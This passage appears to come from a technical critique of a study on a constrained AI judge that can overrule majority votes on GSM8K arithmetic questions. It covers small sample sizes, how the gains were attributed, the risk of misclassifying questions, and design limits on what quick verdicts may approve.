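On the last 30 questions, the judge got 3 right with full power, compared with 6 for a simple vote and 8 for the judge with limits. The limited judge overruled the most common answer eight times and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But these counts are small, and none of the three tests found a significant difference between the judge with limits and the judge without them.

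Part of the gain that Zhang and colleagues report appears to have come from extra work on the problem, which the judge with full power did not have. They attribute the gain entirely to what the judge may overrule. But their arithmetic rule never uses the judge's choice, so the gain on GSM8K comes from solving the problem again. On the final 30 questions, four of the eight changes were newly written answers.

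The study also avoided misclassification, because the system used the benchmark's labels to tell which questions were arithmetic. A real classifier could put an arithmetic question under the rules for documents. The answer might be 8, and that figure can appear in a document for reasons unrelated to the question. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

A developer can guard against errors that no classifier will catch by deciding in advance what a quick verdict is allowed to do. For example, a quick verdict might be enough to choose between two polite replies or to flag a code change for closer inspection, but the change must pass tests before it is approved. If the system then mistakes a risky change for a routine one, the quick verdict still cannot approve it.
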